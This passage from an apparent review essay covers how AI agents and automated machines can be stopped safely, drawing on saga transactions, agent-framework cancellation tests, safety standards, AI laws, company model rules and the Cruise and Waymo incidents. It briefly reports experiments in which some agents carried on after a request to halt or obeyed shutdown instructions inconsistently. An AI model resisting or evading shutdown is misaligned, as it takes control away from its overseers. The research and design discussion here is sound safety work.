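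The code for a saga's compensating actions must survive the stop. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing all of it in the database at the start, or storing the code for each action just before the corresponding step commits. The second option would suit an agent that plans as it goes, because the agent would never complete a step without first storing a way to compensate for it.

A bug in a compensating action may leave the system unable to cancel the job or finish it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose keeping a second version of the action, written differently, or calling in a programmer. They admit that relying on a programmer is inelegant, but the saga holds no locks in the meantime, so customers can keep using their accounts. Gray had suggested that, as a last resort, the compensating action could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

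The database also has to be consistent between steps. In an example from *Sagas*, a job withdraws money from one account, keeps the amount in its own memory, and later pays the money into another account. An audit in between would find money missing. Recording the money in transit in the database solves this. The migrating agent should likewise record there which format each customer's record is in, so that the website can read both formats and a successor can see where to continue. If the agent kept this information only in its working memory, a hard stop would destroy it.

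### Crashing as the normal way to stop

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes eliminating clean shutdowns. Nobody can build a system that never crashes, so software has to survive crashes anyway, and a separate shutdown procedure only adds code that may contain bugs. A *crash-only* program can be stopped only by crashing it and started only by running its recovery procedure. Because recovery runs at every start, engineers are more likely to find its faults than if it ran only in emergencies.

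The off-switch is outside the program and runs none of its code, so it works even if the program is badly faulty. It can also save time. In an informal comparison, Candea and Fox found that Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 48 seconds to restart after a crash. Red Hat 8, a version of Linux, took 104 seconds with a clean shutdown and 75 after a crash. They lost no important data in either case.

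This works only if the program keeps everything important somewhere else, such as a database that can itself survive a crash. The program also holds its resources on a *lease*, which runs out unless the program renews it. Each request includes a note of whether it is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a customer's account number to 5172 is idempotent, but sending the customer an email is not.

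If the migrating agent were crash-only, the operator could kill it in the middle of batch 41 without winding it down first. The database would undo the unfinished batch, the agent's lease on those records would expire, and a new copy of the agent could read the stored progress and continue. Candea and Fox point out that when recovery is this easy, it makes sense to restart a component that is only suspected of failing, because leaving it running may be riskier than restarting a healthy one. The operator would therefore be much less reluctant to stop the agent than a surgeon would be to stop a robot on the fast plan.

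Candea and Fox wrote about Internet services that handle many short tasks, and their design fits other work less well. A restart also resumes the job, so if the job was a mistake, somebody has to cancel it before restarting the agent. A surgical robot could store its plan and records outside itself, but restarting it would not restore the patient's state, which matters most.

### Work that continues after the stop

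All this assumes that stopping the agent also stops its work. Many developers build agents with a *framework*, a library of code for running them. The stop controls in these frameworks are weaker than they look because, according to *Airlock* (2026), most rely on the cooperation of the program doing the work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, a tool may ignore a request to cancel.

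A harness can also report that it has stopped a command when the command is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test, run three times, in which the tester interrupted a 30-second command. Each time, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. If this happened during the migration, staff might start restoring records while the agent's last command was still changing them.

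Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether six frameworks prevent a run's controlled actions from taking effect after a person pauses or cancels the run, or it times out. None fully did. Five could ask a person for approval before an action, but all five paused only the branch of work that needed the approval. Suppose the agent asks for permission to convert batch 41 and, in the same step, begins sending another set of emails. The emails go out while the person is still deciding, and refusing permission doesn't bring them back. In other tests, a tool finished its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

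These basic tests used short programs with no language model, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. When Khan had models control the frameworks, actions escaped a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which the model planned the risky combination. On more realistic tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not arise.

Khan's remedy is to pass every action with an external effect through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause, discards those that the person rejects, ignores repeats, and blocks anything from a cancelled run. It stopped every kind of failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent has no other route to the outside, so the company's mail server would have to refuse messages that hadn't come through the gate.

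The server that runs a language model can also deliver text from cancelled work, because text written for the old plan may still be waiting for delivery when a user changes the plan. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cancelled requests in the ordinary way in 18 trials, and a total of 170 tokens (words or parts of words) from the old plans were still delivered. In one case, the replacement waited 3.21 seconds before the server could start on it.

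Their system, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number and checks the number when it delivers the text. Replacing a plan takes five steps:

1. RETIRE withdraws the old version's authority, so nothing more from it can get through.
2. It stops the old computation at the next safe point.
3. It works out which stored calculations are still valid, such as those for documents that both plans use.
4. It starts the new plan from those calculations.
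5. It frees the rest of the old plan's memory while the new plan runs.

When Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no text from an old plan got through. In controlled comparisons, the new plan's first token arrived a median of 17.1% sooner than with ordinary cancellation and a restart.

RETIRE would catch an instruction to convert batch 41 that was still waiting for delivery when the stop came, but it could not recall one that had already reached the database. Withdrawing authority before saving anything is a good rule for the migration too, because if the company began restoring records while the agent could still write to them, the agent might spoil the restored data.

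### Resuming without repeating work

Frameworks save an agent's progress at checkpoints so that the agent can continue after a pause or crash. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether completed steps would run again when an agent resumed. The five frameworks it tested all behaved differently.

| Framework | Did completed steps run again? |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Not after a pause for approval, but yes after a crash |
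| LlamaIndex Workflows | Not in one way of asking for approval, but yes in another, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI | Yes, although the documentation for its checkpoints rules this out |
| pydantic-graph | No, but a run that crashed in the middle of a step could not resume at all |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Not when the tester restored the same saved state twice |

In the test of CrewAI's checkpoints, one step finished, CrewAI saved the result, and the next step crashed. After the restart, the finished step ran again. The saved state still looked correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the beginning, so the repetition appeared only in a separate record of outside effects. Khan notes that if the step charged a customer's card, the customer would pay twice. In the migration, customers might get the same email twice while the agent's progress record showed nothing wrong.

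Changing when the crash happened didn't stop LangGraph from repeating finished work. Khan ran a short test job that saved its progress in five operations, and killed it after each one in turn. A finished step ran again in all four cases where the crash came before the job was complete.

If a person returned to a saved approval request in LangGraph and gave a different answer, the framework also acted on the first answer again. An operator who approved batch 41 and then returned to the checkpoint to refuse it would have no effect. The fault occurred in all 80 runs with two Claude models, and a better model would not fix it, because it lies in how the framework reads its saved data.

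A single approval can also trigger an action several times if several copies of a program resume at once, as might happen when two servers both restart the migration after a power cut. With sixteen copies, one approval led to sixteen actions in all ten trials. Even a copy that started later could trigger the action again if it was still running, so slow actions were more likely to be repeated.

These results cover particular versions of the frameworks, and Khan does not estimate how often such failures occur in practice. Khan also built a fix for simultaneous copies. Each copy must claim the approval in a shared store before acting, and only one can succeed. For the emails, the company could use Gray's method and give each message a fixed number, so the mail system discards repeats whatever the framework does.

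### Restoring everything that changed

A checkpoint may leave out much of what the agent has changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that LangGraph's checkpoints save only the agent's logical state, such as its progress through a plan, and can't undo what the agent's commands did to the computer. Among newer systems, *Planarian* (2026) saves the agent's files together with its running programs, and Crab monitors the operating system to decide what each checkpoint needs to include. According to Khan, Crab also reuses saved model responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

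Planarian restores only what is inside the agent's *container*, a closed-off part of the computer. A company's customer database would normally be outside it. Rolling back the container could therefore return the agent to the start of the migration while leaving 4,000 customer records in the new format. If the agent trusted its own files and started over, it might try to convert those records again.

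*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls this failure *incomplete restoration*. Deleting part of a conversation from a model's instructions does not undo a change to a file or a message the agent has sent. A complete rollback has to cover the outside environment, the current instructions, the history of the session, the agent's long-term memory and the model server's stored calculations.

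The stored calculations are easy to overlook. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on seven model families. Researchers abandoned a line of work and removed its text from the request, but left the server's calculations in place. These leftover calculations changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the calculations from the remaining text fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep such calculations through a long session, not on those that reuse them only for exactly matching text.

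A rollback should leave some records unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping approvals and the log of the agent's actions in a separate store that the agent can't change. If a rollback erased the list of emails already sent, the agent would have no reason to think it had sent them.

Other people may also have relied on the agent's work. Suppose the billing department has used the converted records in batch 12 to issue invoices. Putting batch 12 back into the old format would leave invoices with account numbers that no longer exist. Ordinary transactions avoid this problem by hiding their results until they commit, but a saga reveals each step's results straight away. *DART* (2026) allows software to roll back a step only if no later committed step has used its results and the rollback doesn't cross an effect that the agent's rules treat as irreversible. If no checkpoint meets both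 conditions, DART rejects the local rollback.

### Steps that nobody can undo

An agent can't take back an email once its software hands it over for delivery, or a payment once the request that takes the money goes through. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second letter of explanation, and for a cheque by telling the bank not to pay it. They accept that there may be no way to compensate for firing a missile. A second email to the 4,000 customers would help, but some would miss it, and others might already have given the new number to somebody else.

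Since software can't undo these steps, the company could reorder the migration to do them last.

| Step | If the agent stops after this step |
|---|---|
| Make converted copies beside the old records, and keep them up to date | The website still uses the old records, so staff can delete the copies or continue later |
| Check the copies | Same as above |
| Switch the website to the copies, while updating the old records too | Staff can switch the website back |
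| Email the new account numbers, while the old numbers still work | Staff can't recall the emails, but customers can use either number |
| Delete the old records | The migration is complete |

In this order, a hard stop halfway through the conversions does no harm to customers, and one halfway through the emails does very little harm. The arrangement needs more storage, and the company has to keep two sets of records consistent for a time. Holding back outside actions also gives people time to catch mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when the system held such actions for a check.

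Some work can't wait in this way. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio before the person it works for can react, and each trade takes effect immediately. Surgery is harder still because the incision has to come first, so the team must plan for somebody to carry on from a resting point, as a saga resumes from a checkpoint.

### Choosing where the checkpoints go

The database, the gate and the stored compensating actions work the same way whatever the agent wants. The company can therefore recover from a stop even if the agent doesn't care about the aftermath, so its designers don't have to give it a concern that might become a reason to resist being stopped. These safeguards also work when an agent carries on after a request to halt, as some did in experiments, provided the operator can cut it off from outside.

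Somebody still has to decide where each step begins and ends. Garcia-Molina and Salem advise looking for natural divisions in the work, and preferably planning for them when designing the database. For example, before a university can issue a diploma, the library has to check for missing books, another office has to check for unpaid bills, and somebody has to record the student's new address. Each of these can be a separate transaction. Choosing the divisions requires knowledge of the particular job, which designers of impact measures had hoped not to need.

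Letting the agent choose the batch size brings back the problem of the fast plan. Suppose converting a record takes a tenth of a second and each commit takes one second. A single batch of 10,000 records takes 1,001 seconds, while 100 batches of 100 take 1,100. A stop at a random moment would lose about 500 seconds of work on average with the single batch and about 5 with the smaller ones. An agent with utility indifference would still choose the single batch, because it is 99 seconds faster when nobody presses the button.

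The company can remove this choice by making the database reject any batch of more than 100 records and any step without a stored compensating action. But a fixed limit can put a checkpoint in the wrong place. If a business customer has 150 linked accounts that only work when they are all in the same format, a stop between two batches would leave the customer unable to use any of them. The agent may be the first to notice the links, so it should be able to propose different boundaries before the migration starts, subject to approval by somebody who knows the data.

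## What standards, laws and developers' rules require of a stop

A company that moves its own database can decide where it is safe to stop. Makers of industrial machines, cars and medical equipment have less freedom, because technical standards and laws govern how their products stop. These rules record what engineers and lawmakers have found it necessary to guard against. Following them doesn't prove that a machine will stop safely, and engineers wrote most of them for machines that do one known job.

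### Cutting the power, or slowing down first

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, recognises three kinds of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them for its customers:

- **Category 0:** the motors and other moving parts lose power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop and then loses it.
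- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. A category 1 stop winds the machine down briefly and then cuts its power. A category 2 stop winds the machine down but leaves its power on so that it can hold its position.

Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for users of the company's robot arms, explains how category 0 and category 1 stops differ in practice. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm follows the path until it stands still. If the arm were holding a scalpel, a small departure from the path could be serious. But the company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of its control system has a fault. In those cases, the system needed for a category 1 stop may be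 the source of the problem.

The standard doesn't rank the categories. The machine's designer provides one or more of them, based on a risk assessment of what could go wrong with each kind of stop. An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or category 1. It has to override everything else the machine is doing and end the dangerous motion as quickly as practicable without creating other hazards.

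As an exception, a machine that would become more dangerous without power may keep it after stopping, but something has to monitor whether the machine stays still. If it moves, the power must go off without creating a new danger. A robot that has stopped with its clamp on an artery is in a similar position, because it needs power to hold on and somebody needs to know if its grip slips.

Other parts of the standard deal with machines that shouldn't stop abruptly. A protective device usually switches off an overheating motor, but a fire pump may be needed most at that moment. For such machines, the device warns the operator, who decides whether to stop the motor. Some machines also can't tolerate the immediate loss of power when somebody uses an emergency switch to cut off the electricity. The designer may then have to protect people from electric shock in another way, so that nobody needs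 the switch. This resembles choosing the staged plan over the fast one, because the designer changes the machine instead of hoping that nobody will have to stop it.

The standard also covers radio-controlled machines. If such a machine loses contact with its operator for longer than the risk assessment allows, it must stop automatically. A note adds that it may first have to move to a predetermined state, because stopping where it is could be dangerous. When contact returns, the machine must not restart until someone deliberately starts it. Likewise, releasing an emergency stop button permits a restart but must not start the machine. Software for AI agents often lacks an equivalent safeguard, and some of the frameworks Khan tested repeated finished work when an agent resumed.

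The EU's Machinery Regulation has similar aims. Under the version of 29 May 2026 on EUR-Lex, an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or let someone trigger them. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it would prevent people from taking the special measures the danger requires. Most machines still need an ordinary control that brings them safely to a complete stop.

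The regulation also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command, and that no moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, fall or fly off. These two requirements are hard to meet together. A crane may have a load in the air when it has to stop, so its designer has to make it able to stop at any moment without dropping the load. Under the regulation, a power cut must not lead to a hazardous situation either.

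When several machines work together, the stop controls must be able to stop all the related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. An AI agent's helpers and scheduled tasks would be the software equivalent. The regulation also says that a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people must be able to correct it at all times. These rules limit the plans a machine can choose, but a surgical robot on the fast plan could stay within its task and space throughout the operation and still be dangerous to stop.

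### A stopped car and a safe car

Stopping a car is more complicated because the danger depends on where the car is. SAE J3016, the usual classification of driving automation, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition. A person or the automated system brings the car to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Doing this, or taking over the driving, is called the *fallback*.

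The classification runs from level 0 to level 5, and responsibility for the fallback passes from the person to the system at level 4. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, it might stop in its lane, pull off the road or drive back to its depot.

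A car stopped in a live lane can therefore be in a minimal risk condition even though another car may hit it, because it may have had no better option. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the stopped car, although driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo have caused trouble by stopping in other people's way. J3016 is a set of definitions, so it leaves regulators to decide how good a stop has to be.

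UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the system can no longer handle the situation, it asks the driver to take over and continues driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre* at least ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car or the system has a severe fault, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

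At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit then takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. So a car that keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins needs roughly half a kilometre of road in which it can still drive itself. When a handover is foreseeable, such as at a motorway exit, the regulation requires the system to ask the driver to take over early enough that the car can stop before that point if nobody responds.

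This requirement to prepare for a stop is more precise than anything in the formal work on shutdown. The car may not continue into a stretch of road where it can neither drive nor stop. A similar rule for the surgical robot would forbid it to begin a step unless it had time to reach a resting point before the step became too difficult for it. The car's rule is easier to write because engineers can calculate a braking distance and almost any driver can take over a car. Experiments on takeover times can test whether ten seconds is long enough for a distracted driver.

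### When the function itself keeps the patient safe

Medical equipment often protects the patient by continuing to work. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires manufacturers to identify each device's *essential performance*. This means the clinical functions whose loss, or degradation beyond limits set by the manufacturer, would create an unacceptable risk. IEC 80601-2-77 adapts the general standard to robotically assisted surgical equipment.

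For the surgical robot, holding a clamp shut would probably be part of its essential performance, while making the next cut would not. A designer who sorts the robot's functions this way knows which ones a stop should end and which it should preserve. The "do nothing" rule for a frozen robot was ambiguous because it didn't make this distinction. IEC 60601-1 also requires that an emergency stop neither create a further mechanical hazard nor interfere with the movements needed to remove the original one. For example, if a robot arm is pressing on a patient, the stop shouldn't keep the staff from moving the arm away.

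These standards were developed for robots that assist a surgeon. The surgeon chooses the plan, watches the operation, and can usually arrange for somebody to continue by hand if the robot fails. A robot that chose by itself between a fast plan and a staged plan would be making a decision that the standards leave to a medical professional. Its designers could still use essential performance to determine what to preserve when the robot stops, but not how often the patient should be able to do without it.

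### Laws about stopping AI

The EU's AI Act applies the idea of a safe stop to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, for example with a stop button or equivalent that halts the system "in a safe state".

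The article doesn't define a safe state, but it says that human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The manufacturer of a surgical robot would therefore struggle to argue that the robot is in a safe state whenever its arms are locked, whatever has happened to the patient. The more natural reading is that the patient must be safe too. A robot on the fast plan would then fail the requirement, because for most of the operation no procedure could stop it without endangering the patient.

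The law still leaves room for argument, because it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and gives the provider (the company that supplies the system) a choice of how to meet the requirement. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to take. The maker of a surgical robot could therefore design in some resting points, tell hospitals to keep a surgeon on call, or do both. If a hospital then failed to provide the surgeon, a stop procedure that looked adequate in the documentation would not protect the patient.

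No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the law, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products listed in another. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the regulation that postponed the original dates came into force on 27 July 2026. There is no record yet of regulators or courts interpreting "a safe state".

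In drafting the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, California lawmakers considered the harm that shutting down a widely used model might do. The bill passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before starting to train such a model, the developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself, and every modified version that the developer controlled.

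The bill would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. It didn't specify what to do if the risk was high, so a developer could have considered the danger to a power grid and either shut the model down anyway or delayed the shutdown because of it.

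The main weakness of this duty is that it applied at the moment of shutdown, when a grid operator that depended on the model might have had no replacement ready. An agent with utility indifference has a similar fault, because it gives weight to the aftermath only after somebody has pressed the shutdown button. SB 1047 partly made up for the duty's late timing by requiring a written safety protocol that described in detail the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown. But the bill didn't specifically require a plan for keeping essential services running afterwards.

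As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) copied the Californian clause almost word for word, but applied it to the deployer, the organisation using AI to run critical infrastructure. The organisation would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have had to maintain a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI, review the plan every year and test it.

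This is the most complete version of the staged plan in any of these laws. It required the organisation that would have to cope with the aftermath to prepare before anyone needed to stop the system. Testing matters because staff at a power company that has relied on AI for several years may no longer remember how to run the grid themselves.

Montana considered a stronger version of California's idea, but MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the requirement to be able to disable the AI and return to human control from the final law. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised guidance. The deployer writes this policy after putting the system into use, and a plan prepared under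 federal requirements is enough. The section doesn't mention a fallback, though a careful operator might still include one.

### Guidance for agents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include AI companies, government institutes and academics, goes further than these laws in that its interruptibility principle covers what the agent has already done as well as what it might do next. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects. That could be the deployer, the company that provides the computing platform, or both.

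Dividing responsibility this way makes sense for the database migration, because the company that runs the database has the log needed to restore it. It makes less sense when the effects have spread, as when the agent has emailed 4,000 customers and no single organisation controls their inboxes. The database could also go unrestored if a cloud provider restored only the agent's container and assumed that the company would restore the database, while the company assumed that the provider would.

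The Consensus draws on practices that companies and research groups have proposed or adopted. IBM describes a "containment ladder", in which an operator can first limit how often an agent uses its tools, then cut off its access to sensitive resources, and finally shut it down permanently. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions into transaction-like bundles that software can reverse as a unit. Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the controls that let a user go back or end a program. These descriptions of good practice come mostly from the companies themselves, and the Consensus doesn't report tests of how well the practices work after a real stop.

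The Consensus quotes Article 14 of the EU's rules on the stop button but leaves out the words about halting in a safe state. Its own definition says that operators should be able to stop an agent "safely", but most of its practical advice is about making sure that the stop works and that the agent can't interfere with it. It says much less about the condition in which the agent should leave unfinished work.

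It also leaves the question of how to retire an agent permanently to future research. The tasks it lists would also be a useful checklist for the end of many ordinary runs: deleting or exporting the data, withdrawing the agent's passwords and permissions, ending any helpers and background tasks, releasing the computing resources, and keeping the evidence of what the agent did.

Two AI companies have published rules for how their models should behave when somebody stops them. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to undermine its overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down. If Anthropic tells Claude to pause or to stop an action, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. If Claude itself has doubts about a task, it should raise them before starting rather than give up halfway, as a surgeon should with an operation.

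These two pieces of advice are compatible. The advice about surgeons limits Claude's freedom to abandon a task, but doesn't let it use unfinished work as a reason to refuse an order to stop. What Claude should do with the unfinished work after such an order is less clear. The constitution does advise it to make its choices reversible during long tasks and to take special care before destructive actions, when waiting for a person's approval is often worthwhile. An agent that followed this advice would leave less of a mess whenever it was stopped.

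The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown as goals of their own. It also says a model working independently should stay within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which sets out what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. Every scope must include a "shutdown timer", a time or condition at which the model stops unless somebody renews its permission.

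If a model knows about a timer in advance, it can prepare. It can avoid starting a long database conversion ten minutes before its permission runs out, just as an agent in Orseau and Armstrong's example could prepare for an interruption at two o'clock every night. An unexpected stop is harder to plan for, but the Model Spec's preference for reversible actions with few side effects helps, as does similar advice in Anthropic's constitution.

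Both documents state how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. In shutdown experiments at Palisade and Google DeepMind, rewording an instruction could greatly change how often a model obeyed, so a general principle in a long document may not determine what a model does in a particular task.

### Who chooses the manner of stopping

The designer, the operator or the agent itself might decide how a system stops. The rules divide this decision in different ways.

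| Rule or guidance | Who chooses how the system stops |
|---|---|
| IEC 60204-1 | The designer, after a risk assessment; the operator can choose only among the stops provided |
| UN Regulation 157 | The carmaker, within limits set by regulators; the driver can take over |
| Level 4 driving in SAE J3016 | The automated system, using manoeuvres that its makers have designed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider, sometimes with measures that the deployer carries out |
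| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, at the time of the shutdown |
| Singapore Consensus | The deployer, using graded steps that the developer has built |
| Anthropic's constitution | The people in charge when they stop Claude; Claude when it has doubts of its own |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The people who agree the scope with the model |

Under the older rules, designers make most of the decisions about how a machine stops, because they have time to think and can test a stop before anybody depends on it. Whoever stops the machine only has to press a button, and the decision isn't left to a machine that may be faulty. This works well for a saw or a crane because the designer can list nearly everything it might be doing when somebody presses the button.

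A designer can't make such a list for a general-purpose agent. The guidance for agents therefore shifts more of the decision to the deployer, who knows the particular job, and some to the agent, which may have the only information on how far the work has got. Both shifts give up some protection, because the deployer may not understand how the agent works and the agent may be faulty.

A Level 4 car chooses where to stop because nobody else can do so in time, but its makers have limited it to manoeuvres they have already tested. A surgical robot could use the same compromise and move to the best approved resting point within reach.

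Even that arrangement starts from a plan that somebody has already chosen. A crane's designer can assess the risk of stopping because the crane will keep lifting things in much the same way. An agent may make a new plan for every job, so one assessment made before it goes on sale can't cover them all. The closest equivalent would be for somebody other than the agent to assess each plan before the agent begins it and decide whether it is safe enough to interrupt.

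## Accidents and disruptions caused by automated stops

Approving a stopping procedure in advance doesn't help if the machine misjudges its situation when carrying it out. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to reach a safer place to stop.

### A car that moved again

Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the report that Cruise (2024) then released includes an analysis by Exponent, a firm of engineering consultants. Exponent timed events from the moment the car touched the pedestrian:

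- **2.9 seconds before:** A Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph in the next lane and threw her into the Cruise car's path.
- **0.25 seconds before:** The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, began to brake and steer away.
- **0 seconds:** It hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then ran over her.
- **1.8 seconds after:** It came to a stop for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with her underneath.
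- **5.8 seconds after:** Its software detected that one wheel was out of step with the others and ordered a stop.
- **8.8 seconds after:** It came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

After a collision, the software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over, instead of a frontal impact, which would have called for an emergency stop.

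A second error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the software would normally have let it stop, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the car started moving to reach a position it was already in.

Cruise said in a public statement, quoted by CalMatters (2023), that the car pulled over "to avoid causing further road safety issues". The car was carrying out a wind-down meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. The wind-down did harm because it relied on the same mistaken assessment of the crash that had led the software to choose it. A hard stop would have left the car blocking a lane with an injured woman underneath, but that would have been better than moving. When the emergency services arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

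The California DMV, which licenses driverless cars, found that pulling over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused further injury. It suspended Cruise's permits. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software.

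In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent safety analysis, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited for a person's instructions before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but it was already pulling over. If it had waited a few seconds longer after its first stop, they could have told it to stay put. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted the car to clear the road quickly because stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic in several well-publicised incidents.

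It is less certain that braking sooner would have prevented the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, about when she landed in its lane. It concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman replies that an immediate response would have been enough. He adds that the car was tracking her when the Nissan hit her a few feet away, and that this collision should have been a warning. Exponent agrees that braking even slightly earlier might have made the impact less severe.

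Standing still in traffic has risks, but they seem to have been modest for Cruise's cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), a closing note from the US road safety regulator, reports that none of the immobilised vehicles reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. The regulator added that the danger depends heavily on where the vehicle is and how easily other drivers can see it. The review did not count delays to other traffic.

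### Cars that waited for an answer

Waiting for a person to help works only if someone is available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also send remote staff a request to confirm its choice.

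The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. As the power cut went on and officials urged residents to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

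A driver who isn't sure whether it is safe to cross a junction should wait, so each car acted sensibly by itself. On an ordinary day, remote staff would soon have answered a waiting Waymo car, but the power cut made many cars unsure at the same time. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

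A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's software treats each car as independent. Similarly, if a hospital has ten surgical robots and one surgeon on call, a fault that stops all ten at once would leave nine patients waiting, even if each robot has an acceptable place to stop.

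Pulling over sooner would probably have helped more than stopping sooner. A car that predicts a long wait could look for a parking space before it reaches the junction, or leave the lane if no answer comes within a minute or so. Waymo ordered its cars to park only after they had contributed to the congestion. Its main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross unlit junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but people will then check fewer of the cars' decisions.

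Waymo said that it introduced its confirmation requests during its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A check that is manageable for a small fleet can therefore become a hazard as the fleet grows, even if the software stays the same. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for the emergency services.

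Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake might combine the problems of both cases. People could be trapped near the cars, which is a reason for the cars to wait for help before moving, while remote staff had thousands of requests or no working connection. SFist (2025) reported calls to rethink the rules for driverless cars in emergencies.

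### Surgical robots that stop themselves

Hospitals have long dealt with automated stops. Surgeons control most surgical robots from a console, but the robots also check themselves for faults. If a robot finds a fault it can't correct, it enters a safety state, and the team must restart it or continue the operation without it.

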